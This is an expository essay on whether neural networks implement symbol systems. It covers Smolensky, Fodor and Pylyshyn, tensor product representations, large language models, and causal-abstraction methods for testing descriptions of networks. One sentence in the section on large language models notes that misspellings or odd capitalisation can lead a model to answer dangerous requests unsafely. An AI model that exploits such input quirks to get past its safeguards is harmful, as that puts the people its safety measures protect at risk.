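Smolensky accepted much of the argument. He agreed that, taken literally, the macro theory is wrong if the micro theory is right, and that Newton's rigid bodies cannot exist in a quantum world. He also agreed that symbols with the "hard and stable existence" of the older models will probably not emerge from networks. But he thought science should keep the macro theory, because Newtonian explanations are at least as important as quantum ones within the Newtonian domain. He also thought that Stich had drawn the wrong lesson from heat, because the kinetic theory vindicated thermodynamics even if there is no caloric fluid.

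Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines illustrates this. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid, caloric, that flows from hot to cold, and he concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat it can turn into work is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures in kelvin. An engine running between 450 and 300 kelvin can convert at most a third. Physicists still accept this limit, although they no longer believe in caloric. If symbols are like caloric, Smolensky has saved the theory, but Stich is still right that its entities do not exist.

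Putnam, in *Realism and Reason*, offers a way to save the entities as well. He held that most theoretical terms can be taken to keep their reference when theories change, because earlier theories are very often limiting cases of later ones. On this view, Newton and Einstein were both writing about mass, despite their disagreements. If networks approach symbol systems in some limit, as limitivism claims, the word "symbol" might keep its reference too. But a limit doesn't guarantee that a term keeps its reference. Statistical mechanics yields the laws of thermodynamics in a limit, yet "caloric" refers to nothing.

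Dennett was writing about beliefs, which face the same threat as symbols, and he rejected the assumption that they must either exist as viruses do or not exist at all. His alternative is a test for whether a pattern is real. He prints a pattern of five black bars six times, each time as ten rows of ninety dots, with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. It may be shorter to state the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) and then list the exceptions. If a share p of the dots is wrong, the exceptions take about

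900 · (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

bits. That is 73 bits for 1% noise and 730 for 25%. With 50% noise it is 900, so the rule saves nothing. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows some description of the data that is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard, symbolic rules with exceptions can describe a real pattern in a network, even if no part of the network stores them.

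Dennett's other example bears more directly on Stich's argument. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A five-cell pattern called the *glider* reappears every four ticks, one square further along the diagonal. No cell moves, and the glider soon contains none of the cells it started with. Yet people can aim a glider, block it and use streams of gliders as parts of a working computer. So an entity can be real without a stable group of elements to embody it, and Stich's observations about retraining do not prove that there are no symbols. However, a fixed rule can locate a glider at every tick, and nobody in 1988 had shown that a fixed rule could locate symbols in a trained network.

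Dennett's view requires accepting that two different patterns may be equally real. Two people might interpret the same woman's behaviour by different schemes, both compact and reliable over the long run, and still disagree about whether she will take her own life. Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact about which scheme describes her real beliefs, even after one prediction has come true. He also declines to say whether his position is a kind of realism. Wallace (2024) applies the idea to the different objects that physics describes at different scales and finds that it gives only part of the answer. For him, the rest comes from the idea that mathematical structure is more basic than objects.

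In 1990, Jay Rosenberg objected to the comparison with physics. He agreed with Smolensky about what it would take for network models to relate to symbolic models as micro theories relate to macro theories, but denied that they do. A programmer designs a symbolic program so that its formal steps respect the meanings of its symbols. Rosenberg thought it would be something of a miracle if the statistical behaviour of many units matched such a program even approximately, unless someone had built the network to implement it. He recommended a division of labour between the two kinds of model. If Rosenberg is right, the second premise of Stich's argument fails, but Smolensky also loses his reason for trusting symbolic explanations of networks.

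Dennett points out that a system that adapts to a task may come to follow sensible rules without storing them, much as the shape of a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. If a learning procedure keeps adjusting a network towards the answers a good rule would give, it is unsurprising that the network's answers come close to the rule's. This explains only why the answers agree, and the network's intermediate steps may still be nothing like the program's.

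### When to believe in the macro entities

A well-defined state map is not enough to make something worth believing in. Dennett's "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. The socks' locations determine its position exactly, but it is useless. A centre of gravity is just as abstract, but simple laws describe how it moves.

Laws are not sufficient either. For the oscillator with two wave packets, the mean position obeyed Newton's equation exactly, although the particle was almost never there. This justifies using the mean to predict averages, but not believing that a particle is travelling along that path. Similarly, when a symbolic rule predicts a network's answers but nobody knows whether anything inside the network corresponds to the symbols, we are justified in using the rule only to make predictions.

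Belief in a macro entity is reasonable when one fixed state map identifies it throughout the domain, when its state makes the remaining micro detail irrelevant to within the tolerance, and when changing it has the effect the macro theory predicts. Temperature meets these conditions. A pan of water at 60 degrees behaves the same whether someone heated it with a flame or by stirring. Caloric failed the last condition in 1798, when Count Rumford bored cannon with a blunt tool and found that friction produced heat for as long as the horses turned the machine, whereas a body containing a fixed stock of fluid should eventually run out of it.

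A symbol for echidnas could meet the same conditions without having any units of its own. One fixed state map would have to pick out its pattern across many sentences about echidnas. Changing that pattern would have to change the network's answers about echidnas but not about camels.

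## Do neural networks implement symbol systems?

A network with a well-behaved symbol for echidnas might still be just an unusual way of running an ordinary symbol system. In 1988, the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that running symbol systems is the only role networks can have in a theory of thought. Broadbent had reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing levels, but Fodor and Pylyshyn based their argument on a property of thinking that they called *systematicity*.

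A mind is systematic if, whenever it can think one thought, it can also think others that combine the same ideas differently. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, whether or not they believe it. The Hungarian a tourist learns from a phrase book is not systematic, because he may be able to say "the doctor needs a taxi" without knowing how to say "the taxi needs a doctor".

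The argument has five steps:

1. Human thought is systematic, and this is no coincidence.
2. Only structured symbols explain it. The thought that John loves the girl contains symbols for John, loving and the girl in certain positions, and the mind processes thoughts by rules that depend on those positions. The same symbols and rules also work for the reverse thought.
3. If a network's states have no such structure, the network cannot explain systematicity.
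4. If its states do have such structure, the network implements a symbol system.
5. A network is therefore either a poor theory of thought or a theory of how the brain runs a symbol system.

If each idea in a network has its own unit, switching on the units for John, loving and the girl produces the same state for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Adding a unit for each whole thought doesn't help, because a single unit has no parts. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, repeats one of their examples, a network with one unit for P, one for Q and one for "P and Q". A connection from the "P and Q" unit can switch on the P unit, so the network makes the right inference. But nothing in the "P and Q" unit refers to P, and the network cannot form "P and Q and R" without another unit.

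A network of neurons could be running a symbol system, so the fact that the brain is a network of neurons doesn't establish a network theory of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn count any level at which states represent the world as a level of cognition. Defenders of a network theory therefore have to show that the states that represent things, such as John and the girl, interact as units in a network do.

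### A gap in the argument

Everyone in this dispute accepts that networks can implement general-purpose computers, and that computers can run symbol systems. So some networks can represent both thoughts and keep them apart. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, noticed that the argument, if it worked, would rule out these networks too. The argument first shows that a network with one unit per concept cannot represent structure. It then extends this result to all networks, on the grounds that it makes no difference whether a concept occupies one unit or many. Neither step makes an exception for networks that implement computers. Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves that life could not have arisen on any planet and, when someone mentions the Earth, replies that she has at least shown there is no life anywhere else.

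He traced the mistake to the claim that representing a concept with one unit is equivalent to representing it with many. If each concept has one unit, the same unit always represents John. In a computer, the symbol for John occupies different memory cells depending on its role in the sentence, so in a network that implements the computer, different units represent John at different times. A pattern spread over many units can also vary with John's role, whether or not the network implements a computer.

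Some readers take the argument to cover every system without explicit symbols, network or not. That version is valid, but it assumes that only explicit symbols could explain systematicity, and Chalmers found little support for this in the article. His criticism shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, although it might still be true. To refute the conclusion, someone had to find a network that represents structure without implementing a symbol system.

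### Implementationalism, eliminativism and limitivism

Fodor and Pylyshyn's position is implementationalism. If it is right, psychologists can describe thought exactly in terms of symbols, and networks matter mainly to people who study the brain. Eliminativists hold that networks explain thought, so the theory of cognition can do without symbols. (Fodor and Pylyshyn used "Eliminativist" for people who want to drop mental representation altogether. They did not apply it to network modellers, because modellers say what their units represent.) James McClelland and colleagues came close to eliminativism in a 2010 article, *Letting structure emerge*. They regarded symbolic structures as occasionally useful abstractions with no real basis in the processes that produce thought. Eliminativism as Smolensky defined it goes further, treating any resemblance between a symbolic theory and a network as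 an accident.

Smolensky rejected both eliminativism and implementationalism in favor of limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit and otherwise realize them only approximately. Touretzky called his 1988 article a sort of "Eliminativist Manifesto", while another commentator, Hanson, took it for a strong form of implementationalism. In his reply, Smolensky attributed these readings to the "Extremist Fallacy", the assumption that these are the only two positions available.

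Smolensky expected symbolic rules to describe some kinds of thinking better than others. A beginner in German may recall the rule that the verb goes to the end of a subordinate clause, and apply it word by word. In Smolensky's account, a network can store such a rule as a pattern of activation. When a situation matches the rule's condition, the part of the pattern that encodes the condition brings back the rest, including what to do. Symbolic rules describe this process closely. With practice, learning adjusts the weights until the network produces the right output before it has had time to retrieve the rule. Symbolic rules describe this fluent process only crudely, so on this account a symbolic model of a skill should fit beginners better than experts.

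### A network that solves circuit problems

Smolensky's main example of limitivism is a small network that he and Mary Riley built to answer questions about an electrical circuit. Suppose a 9-volt battery sends current through two resistors in series, of 100 and 200 ohms. The current is 30 milliamps, with 3 volts across the first resistor and 6 across the second. Replacing the second resistor with a 350-ohm one lowers the current to 20 milliamps and changes the voltages to 2 and 7. The network represents only the direction of each change, so the right answer here is that the current and the first voltage go down and the second voltage goes up.

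A student would reach this answer by applying laws one at a time. The total resistance has gone up and the battery is the same, so the current must go down. The first resistor has not changed, so its voltage goes down with the current. The two voltages still add up to 9 volts, so the second resistor's voltage must go up.

The network spreads its knowledge of each of these laws across many units. One set of units encodes whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The units in a second set are what Smolensky calls *knowledge atoms*, each connected to one combination of changes that the physics allows. By Ohm's law, for instance, voltage is current times resistance. Of the 27 ways to combine up, down and same for these three quantities, the law allows 13. It does not allow the voltage to rise when current and resistance both fall. The network's knowledge of Ohm's law consists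 of many atoms, one for each allowed combination.

Each connection acts as a *soft constraint*, which favours certain combinations of activations but can lose out to other connections. A number called *harmony*, H, measures how well a state of the whole network satisfies all the constraints together. The question fixes some of the units. The others switch on and off at random, with a bias towards higher harmony, and a setting called the *computational temperature*, T, controls how random they are. Given enough time at one temperature, the network is in any particular state with a probability proportional to

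e^(H/T).

Suppose the right answer has the highest harmony and a hundred wrong answers each fall short of it by 1. At T = 1, the network gives the right answer less than 3% of the time. At T = 0.1 it does so 99.5% of the time, and that probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. The procedure lowers the temperature gradually, and Smolensky says that with a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably ends up at the right answer. Under these conditions, we can predict its answers from the laws of circuits, just as we could if someone had written those laws into it.

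Under other conditions the laws no longer predict the answers. If the temperature falls too quickly, the network can get stuck in a state that violates some constraints. If the question leaves out a necessary fact, several answers have equally high harmony, and the network settles on one of them. If the question contains contradictory information, such as that current and resistance both rose while the voltage fell, no answer satisfies every constraint. Given enough time, the network then ends in a state that satisfies as many as possible. In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasons by logic alone could give any answer.

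This is refinement, because the soft constraints yield the laws within a domain and also account for the network's behaviour outside it. Even within the domain, the laws describe the final answer better than the process that produces it. Individual units change hundreds of times before the network reaches a solution. Groups of these changes settle one part of the answer after another, in essentially the same order as a rule-following program, but no single change amounts to applying a rule. Riley and Smolensky built the physics into the network by hand, so it shows that limitivism is possible, but not that learning produces such networks or that brains work this way.

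### Tensor product representations

The circuit network always deals with the same few quantities, so it does not help with John and the girl. Touretzky gave an example of the difficulty. If John walks into a restaurant where Mary is a waitress, we expect Mary to bring the menu and John to read it, because we know what waitresses and customers do, whoever they are. To use this knowledge, a network needs some equivalent of a *variable*, a place that different people can fill, and Touretzky suspected that networks might have to reimplement symbols to get one.

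Smolensky's proposal was the tensor product representation. The simplest case is a string of two letters. Let the vector (1, 2) stand for the letter A and (3, 1) for B. Let p₁ = (0.6, 0.8) stand for the first position and p₂ = (0.8, −0.6) for the second. To *bind* A to the first position, multiply each entry of A by each entry of p₁, which gives four numbers. Then bind B to the second position and add the results:

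```
A in first position     B in second position     sum

   0.6    0.8               2.4   −1.8           3   −1
   1.2    1.6               0.8   −0.6           2    1
```

Four units with activations 3, −1, 2 and 1 represent the string AB. BA would give 2.6, 1.8, 2.2 and −0.4, so the representation depends on the order of the letters.

To find out which letter is in the first position, take the inner product of each row with p₁. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is A. In general, this calculation gives

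(p₁ · p₁) A + (p₂ · p₁) B.

Here p₁ · p₁ is 1 and p₂ · p₁ is 0, so A is recovered exactly. If the positions overlap, the result includes some of B. With an overlap of 0.1, the result is (1.3, 2.1), which is much closer to A than to B. If the second position is (1, 0), the overlap is 0.6 and the result is (2.8, 2.6). This is closer to B, so picking the nearest letter gives the wrong one.

Letters can sometimes be recovered exactly even when their positions overlap. If the positions are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the vector (0, 1.25) reads out the first letter. Its inner product is 1 with the first position and 0 with the second, so the result is exactly A. Every position has a vector like this as long as no position is a weighted sum of the others. But vectors with two entries allow only two such positions, so if a third letter is added in a third position, no readout of this kind can recover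 all three letters exactly for every choice of letters.

Using vectors with more entries keeps the errors small enough to correct. Two random vectors of length 1 with 1,000 entries each typically have an inner product of about 0.03. If a string has a hundred other letters and each adds an error of about that size, with random signs, the total error is about a third of the length of a letter's vector. If the letters' vectors are also random and have many entries, replacing the result with the nearest letter's vector will almost always remove the error completely, just as a logic gate removes interference from a voltage.

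The same method works for sentences, by binding John to the position of the one who loves and the girl to the position of the one loved. It also works for nested structures. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, reports a proof that vectors can encode branching trees of any depth, and that a single multiplication by fixed weights can build a tree or extract one of its parts. The proof uses vectors with infinitely many entries, so a real network could do this exactly only up to some depth.

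### Whether the letters are really there

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to this scheme in 1990. When someone writes AB on paper, the paper contains an A, but the network contains only the activations 3, −1, 2 and 1. The numbers that encode A in the first position (0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6) are not the activations of any units. Fodor and McLaughlin therefore called such constituents "imaginary" and argued that they cannot cause anything because they are not present. If a network first recovers A and then works with it, the constituent becomes real, but then the network is processing an ordinary symbol.

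Smolensky's answer, as he put it in 2012, accepts that the network does not operate on symbols. It computes the same function as a symbolic program, but no procedure over symbols describes how it gets from input to output. Reversing the two letters is a simple example. Take each row (a, b) of the sum and replace it with

(0.96a + 0.28b, 0.28a − 0.96b).

The row (3, −1) becomes (2.6, 1.8) and the row (2, 1) becomes (2.2, −0.4). Together, the new rows represent BA. The same four weights reverse any pair of letters, including letters that nobody considered when choosing the weights. No units hold the vector for A or for B at any point.

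Chalmers got a similar result from a network that had learned its weights. He used 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael", with five choices for each name and for the verb, and their 125 passive forms. One network learned to compress every sentence into 13 activations and decode them back into the sentence. A second network learned to turn the 13 activations for an active sentence into the 13 for its passive, using 75 of the pairs. On the remaining 50 active sentences, all its outputs decoded to the right passive, though it should have failed on these if it had only memorized the training pairs. Training in the opposite direction worked equally well.

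Chalmers concluded that networks can respond to structure without extracting the parts. The experiment is small, and as he says, people do not need to see more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. The second network also had a hidden layer, where something like extraction might have happened. The letter-reversing weights avoid this doubt because they work in a single step.

The activations 3, −1, 2 and 1 can also be written as the sum of many other sets of bindings. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as positions, for example, they would encode the letters (3, 2) and (−1, 1). Evidence that the network represents A and B therefore has to come from the rest of the network, not from these four numbers alone. If replacing A's contribution with another letter's always changes the output in the way that changing the first letter should, it is reasonable to call A a cause of the output,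 even though no single unit encodes it.

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that showing a network can be systematic is not enough, because someone could just as easily wire one that can represent "John loves the girl" only if it can also represent the last of the Mohicans. They concluded that networks do not explain why human thought *has* to be systematic. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. (Symbol systems need not be systematic either, since a programmer can write one that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John".) On his view, a theory has to explain why brains become systematic when they develop under normal conditions. In 1993 network researchers had no such explanation, but he saw no reason to think it impossible.

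### Whether exact tensor products implement symbols

The letter-reversing weights meet Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, but they are a problem for limitivism. Suppose the state map takes the four activations to the pair of letters they encode, and the macro rule is "swap the letters". The square then commutes exactly for every pair, so the network implements the rule.

The representation also looks more conventional in other coordinates. If the positions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations for AB would be 1, 3, 2 and 1, with the vector for A in the left column and the vector for B in the right, so each letter would have its own memory slot. Smolensky's position vectors can also be at right angles and of length 1, as p₁ and p₂ are. An implementationalist could therefore say that his memory is a computer's memory described in different coordinates.

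As with floating-point arithmetic, whether the network implements the macro description depends on which description we mean. If the description lists only the strings before and after, the network implements it. Smolensky's claim that no procedure over symbols describes the process is still correct if the description includes intermediate steps, such as copying the first letter to a spare memory cell, because the network has only one step and nothing in it corresponds to them. The four weights are the sum of two operations, one that moves the first letter to the second position and one that moves the second letter to the first, but the network never carries out either separately.

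Exact tensor products therefore support limitivism only if the network also uses states that symbols cannot describe. The vector (2, 1.5), for example, is halfway between A and B. If the network always turns such a blend into the nearest letter before using it, we can leave the blend out of the domain, as we did with voltages in the gap between 0 and 1. But if blends have effects of their own, we cannot predict the outcome from letters alone. In Smolensky's later theory, one process moves the activations through a continuous space towards higher harmony, while another pushes them towards states that encode discrete structures. He uses the combination to model speakers whose grammar has strict rules but who still make errors.

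Context can also make the match inexact. In his 1988 article, Smolensky discusses a network whose pattern for coffee depends on what the coffee is in. The patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can resemble each other enough to have similar effects, but they are not identical. A symbol system would use the same symbol for coffee in both cases and represent the container with other symbols around it.

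Two of the commentaries on the article questioned whether inexactness matters. Robert Van Gulick pointed out that a brain probably doesn't match any formal model exactly, so by Smolensky's standard it might not implement a neural network either. Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton thought a brain might really be a symbol system even if it falls short of an ideal specification. Smolensky replied that he was using "implementation" in exactly the sense it has for digital computers. A looser sense of the word would also cover refinement.

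### Whether psychologists can ignore the implementation

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that networks are a theory of implementation, but denied that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. One of their arguments starts from the speed of neurons, which are so slow that a mental process lasting less than a second can take only about a hundred steps in sequence. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second. A program that adds by repeatedly subtracting 1 from one number and adding 1 to the other would give the right sum but need a million steps, so the brain cannot be running it.

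An implementationalist can accept this, because an exact macro description need not include speed. Chater and Oaksford's argument about everyday reasoning is harder to accommodate, because it concerns which conclusions people reach. Suppose I see Fred walk past my window at nine and infer that he is about to buy his morning paper. The inference fails on Christmas Day, or if someone is mugging Fred, or if he is already reading *The Times*. A symbol system needs a clause for every exception, and the list has no obvious end.

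Networks can handle some such cases through similarity. Chater and Oaksford take an example from Hinton and colleagues in which a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. The pattern for gorillas resembles the pattern for chimpanzees, so the new weights also make the network more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions. Specific information about gorillas can override this conclusion, and no one has to write a rule about gorillas or a list of exceptions. Chater and Oaksford call this a toy example, and it is much simpler than the case of Fred and his paper.

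If the conclusion depends on how similar two patterns are, and the symbols for the animals do not record this similarity, then two micro states with the same symbols can lead to different conclusions. The square then does not commute. So although Chater and Oaksford call networks a theory of implementation, their view in this case is closer to limitivism. An implementationalist could restore the exact match by adding degrees of similarity to the macro description, but enough additions of this kind would turn the symbolic theory into a description of the network.

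### What large language models change

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that networks can now do much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required symbols. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Later models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by proving in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes.

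The improvement in systematic generalization came partly from scale and partly from *meta-learning*, in which a network practices generalizing by training on many small learning problems, each with its own examples and new test cases. New network designs alone were not enough, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalize systematically. Models are still not perfectly systematic. A misspelling or an unusual capital letter can make a model answer a dangerous request unsafely when it would otherwise have handled it safely. People are not perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge whether an argument is valid partly by what they already know about its subject.

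Systematic behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for symbols in the head than it seemed in 1988. An implementationalist can still reply that training has produced an implementation of a symbol system inside the network. Griffiths and colleagues leave this open, though they suspect the truth lies between implementation and elimination. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) endorses limitivism outright, because tests on a wide range of trained networks found structures close to tensor products.

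Griffiths and colleagues keep a role for symbols at Marr's highest level, which concerns what a system computes and why. The networks they discuss learned from data that symbolic systems generated, such as sentences, computer code and mathematics. We can therefore explain much of what such a network does by identifying the symbolic system it approximates, but this doesn't explain how the network does it.

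The amount of training data also matters for Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for an explanation of why thought has to be systematic. Large language models learn from trillions of words, whereas children need something like 10 to 100 million, and models trained on that amount have much less impressive linguistic abilities. Language models thus show that learning can make a network largely systematic, but they do not yet explain how children become systematic with far less data.

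## Testing a higher-level description by intervening on the network

Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that a letter inside a tensor product could cause anything. Experimenters can test this in an artificial network, where they can overwrite any activation, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes as the higher-level description predicts. Nobody can do this to a brain or an economy with the same precision. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to work out which algorithms trained networks use, routinely run such experiments, and they need a standard, such as causal abstraction, for deciding when the results support a higher-level description.

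### Adding interventions to the state map

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables. Someone who thinks a network calculates (a + b) × c by adding first can write this as a model with two rules, s = a + b and y = s × c. The network is also a causal model, with a variable for every activation. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the value its rule would give, and leaves the other rules unchanged. If c is 5 and we set s to 7, y is 35 regardless of a and b.

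Let N(x, i) be the complete state of the network on input x after intervention i, and let A(x, j) be the state of the higher-level model on the same input after intervention j. Besides the state map h, we now need a map w that pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the model. In essence, the definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give in *Causal Abstraction* is that the model fits exactly if

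h(N(x, i)) = A(x, w(i))

for every input and every intervention on an agreed list. If i is "do nothing", this is the condition for implementation again, with a whole run as the single step. The other interventions force the network into states that it would not have reached on that input, and the match has to survive there too. Chalmers made a similar demand when he objected that Putnam had matched only one run of the rock. In the usual version of the definition, each variable of the model must also have its own group of units, much as Chalmers required separate physical regions.

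One example in the same paper is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Three hidden units calculate the first number minus the second, the second minus the first, and the sum of both, with negative results replaced by zero. The output is half the total of these three values. Given 7 and 4, the hidden units have values 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. A natural description is that the network checks which number is larger and then outputs it, and this description predicts the correct output for every pair of positive numbers.

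When we run the network on 2 and 9, the first two hidden units are 0 and 7. We then copy those two activations into the run on 7 and 4. Under the check-and-choose description, the copied activations mean that the second number is larger, so the network should output 4. Instead it outputs half of 0 + 7 + 11, which is 9. A better description is that the network adds the difference between the numbers to their sum and halves the result. With an inserted difference of 7, this correctly gives 9. Geiger and colleagues present the check-and-choose description as an exact abstraction of the network, but it is exact only if the list of interventions excludes this kind of copying.

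The list is therefore part of the domain of validity. It can't include every intervention, because some interventions on a macro variable make no sense. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of changing the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

### Swapping a state between two runs

An *interchange intervention* replaces hidden activations with ones the network produced on another input, so the experimenter knows which value of a + b they are supposed to represent. If the experimenter instead set a hidden unit to an arbitrary number such as 0.37, nobody could tell which value that meant.

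Suppose we suspect that a certain group of units holds a + b. We run the network on (2, 3, 4), where a + b is 5 and the output is 20, and record the group's activations. Then we run it on (1, 1, 5), where the output is normally 10, but overwrite the group with the recorded activations. The matching intervention on the model sets s to 5 while c stays at 5, so the output should be 25. Other guesses about the group lead to other outputs:

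| What the group holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | 10 |
| a × c, which the network later adds to b × c | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| a alone | (2 + 1) × 5 = 15 |
| the final answer | 20 |
| a + b | 5 × 5 = 25 |

If the output is 25, the network has treated 1 + 1 as 5. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for calling a pattern of activations a representation of a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to cause mistakes like this one, by inserting activations from another input so that the network treats the current input as having a property it lacks. A correlation between the group and a + b would show only that the group carries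 information about a + b.

We would also get 25 if the group held a and b separately instead of their sum, because the swap would replace both. To rule this out, we would have to swap smaller parts of the group.

A single correct result could also be luck, so researchers try many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the model give the same output. To interpret this number, readers need to know what a group of units with no effect on the answer would score. If a and b each range from 1 to 10, two random runs have the same a + b about 6.7% of the time. In those cases the swap should change nothing, so a group with no effect scores about 6.7%. On a yes-or-no question, it might score 50% or more.

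For small enough tasks, one can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The higher-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and compares the two. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs. That makes 6,561 ways to copy one of these variables from one run into another, and 531,441 ways to copy both from two different runs. The network's output matches the model's in every case, so the network implements the model for these inputs and interventions.

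### Finding what to swap

In a trained network, a variable rarely has its own units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 only if its two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units encode the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit's activation depends on both inputs. The input (1, 0) produces the activations (0.94, −0.34), the input (0, 1) produces (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produces their sum, (1.28, 0.60). The output weights undo the rotation.

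Suppose we want to copy the first input from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1). The result should be the state for (1, 1). If we copy the first hidden unit, we get (0.94, 0.94), which is not the state for any input. We have to copy the part of the state that lies along the direction d = (0.94, −0.34) instead:

new state = old state + (d · source − d · old state) d,

where "source" is the state from the other run and the dots are inner products. Here d · source is 1 and d · old state is 0, so the new state is (0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, −0.34) = (1.28, 0.60), as it should be.

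In this network we know the direction because someone chose it. *Distributed alignment search* is a method for learning it in a trained network. The researcher chooses a layer, a variable of the higher-level model and a number of directions, say 64. A computer starts with 64 arbitrary directions at right angles to one another, swaps the parts of the state that lie along them, and compares the network's outputs with the model's. It then adjusts the directions slightly to make the outputs agree better, and repeats this many times without changing the network's weights. The final directions span a *subspace*, which is the part of the layer's state to swap. When researchers trained a network on the task with the pairs of shapes, its weights did not show how it worked, but the search found directions for which the pair-by-pair algorithm fits the network.

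Since the search adjusts the directions until the model's predictions come true, researchers have to measure accuracy on input pairs that the search did not use. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that the search had many directions to adjust.

### Worst cases and averages

Most descriptions of trained networks fail some swaps. Beckers and colleagues measure how badly a description fails by the distance between the two sides of the exact condition. The simplest version takes the worst case,

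max d(h(N(x, i)), A(x, w(i))),

over all inputs x and all interventions i on the list. If the worst case is at most ε, the description fits to within a tolerance of ε. If it is zero, the abstraction is exact. The distance d depends on what the researcher cares about. Interchange intervention accuracy, for instance, treats an answer of 24 in place of 25 as just as wrong as an answer of 700, while a numerical distance would distinguish them.

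Judging a higher-level description by its worst case can be too strict. For example, someone could bring a room's average temperature to 21 degrees by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and no useful theory of room temperature covers that. But this will almost never happen if the heater has a fan. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that averages over the ways to carry out a macro intervention, weighted by how likely each way is. This partly answers the problem that Spirtes and Scheines raised about total cholesterol, provided we know how people will intervene. The version also averages over background conditions, but it still takes the maximum over macro interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy averages over the interventions as well.

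A description can have high average accuracy and still fail for a whole class of inputs. Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c, where a, b and c each run from 1 to 20, and a group of units always holds a + b. When c is 20, the network computes the answer without using this group. If we leave out swaps between runs that have the same a + b, the swaps fail exactly when the run that receives the activations has c = 20. This happens in one of 20 cases, so the accuracy is 95%. But if we insert a sum of 5 into the run on (1, 1, 20), we expect 100 and get 40, and the description fails in the same way for every other input with c = 20. A network that failed at random in one of 20 cases would have the same accuracy, but the description would be right 95% of the time for that network even when c is 20. A researcher who tries only 20 random swaps has a 36% chance of never testing a case where c is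 20.

The averaged measure of Beckers and colleagues would miss this problem too, because it averages over inputs, and the description fails for each inserted sum on the same 5% of them. But the measure takes the maximum over interventions, so it would detect a network that handles every inserted sum correctly except 2. Only one in 400 combinations of a and b adds up to 2, so the accuracy would still be above 99.7%, even though the description fails on every input when the inserted sum is 2.

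Another remedy is to look for a set of inputs on which the description never fails. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) represented 1,000 inputs as points and joined two points if swaps between those inputs worked in both directions. They then searched for the largest set in which every point was joined to every other, because the abstraction is exact within such a set.

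### Different descriptions for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found this method too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps an input out of a set. They also noted that a score of 70% could mean the description is mostly right or completely misleading. They proposed combining several descriptions, each for different inputs.

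They first trained the small version of GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. For each of its 12 layers, they tested whether the layer held one of the numbers separately, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, the only fully accurate description was the one that mentions just the total. That description is trivial, because the network could hardly give the right answer if the layer didn't carry enough information to determine it. The most accurate description involving a sum of two numbers was that the network adds the first two. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it reaches the second number it has already processed the first but not the third.

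The intermediate layers therefore seemed to hold different quantities for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues divided the inputs among several descriptions and assigned any remaining inputs to the trivial one. They call the share of inputs that get a non-trivial description the *strength* of the combination. Requiring higher accuracy usually reduces strength.

Their clearest figures come from a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as working out whether "not (not X and Y)" is true. When they required 100% accuracy in layer 10, a single description covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of descriptions covered 75% and another covered 88%. The 75% combination assumes that the layer still holds the original value of X for some inputs and has already applied the "not" in front of X for others. When they required only 80% accuracy, both single descriptions and combinations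 covered every input.

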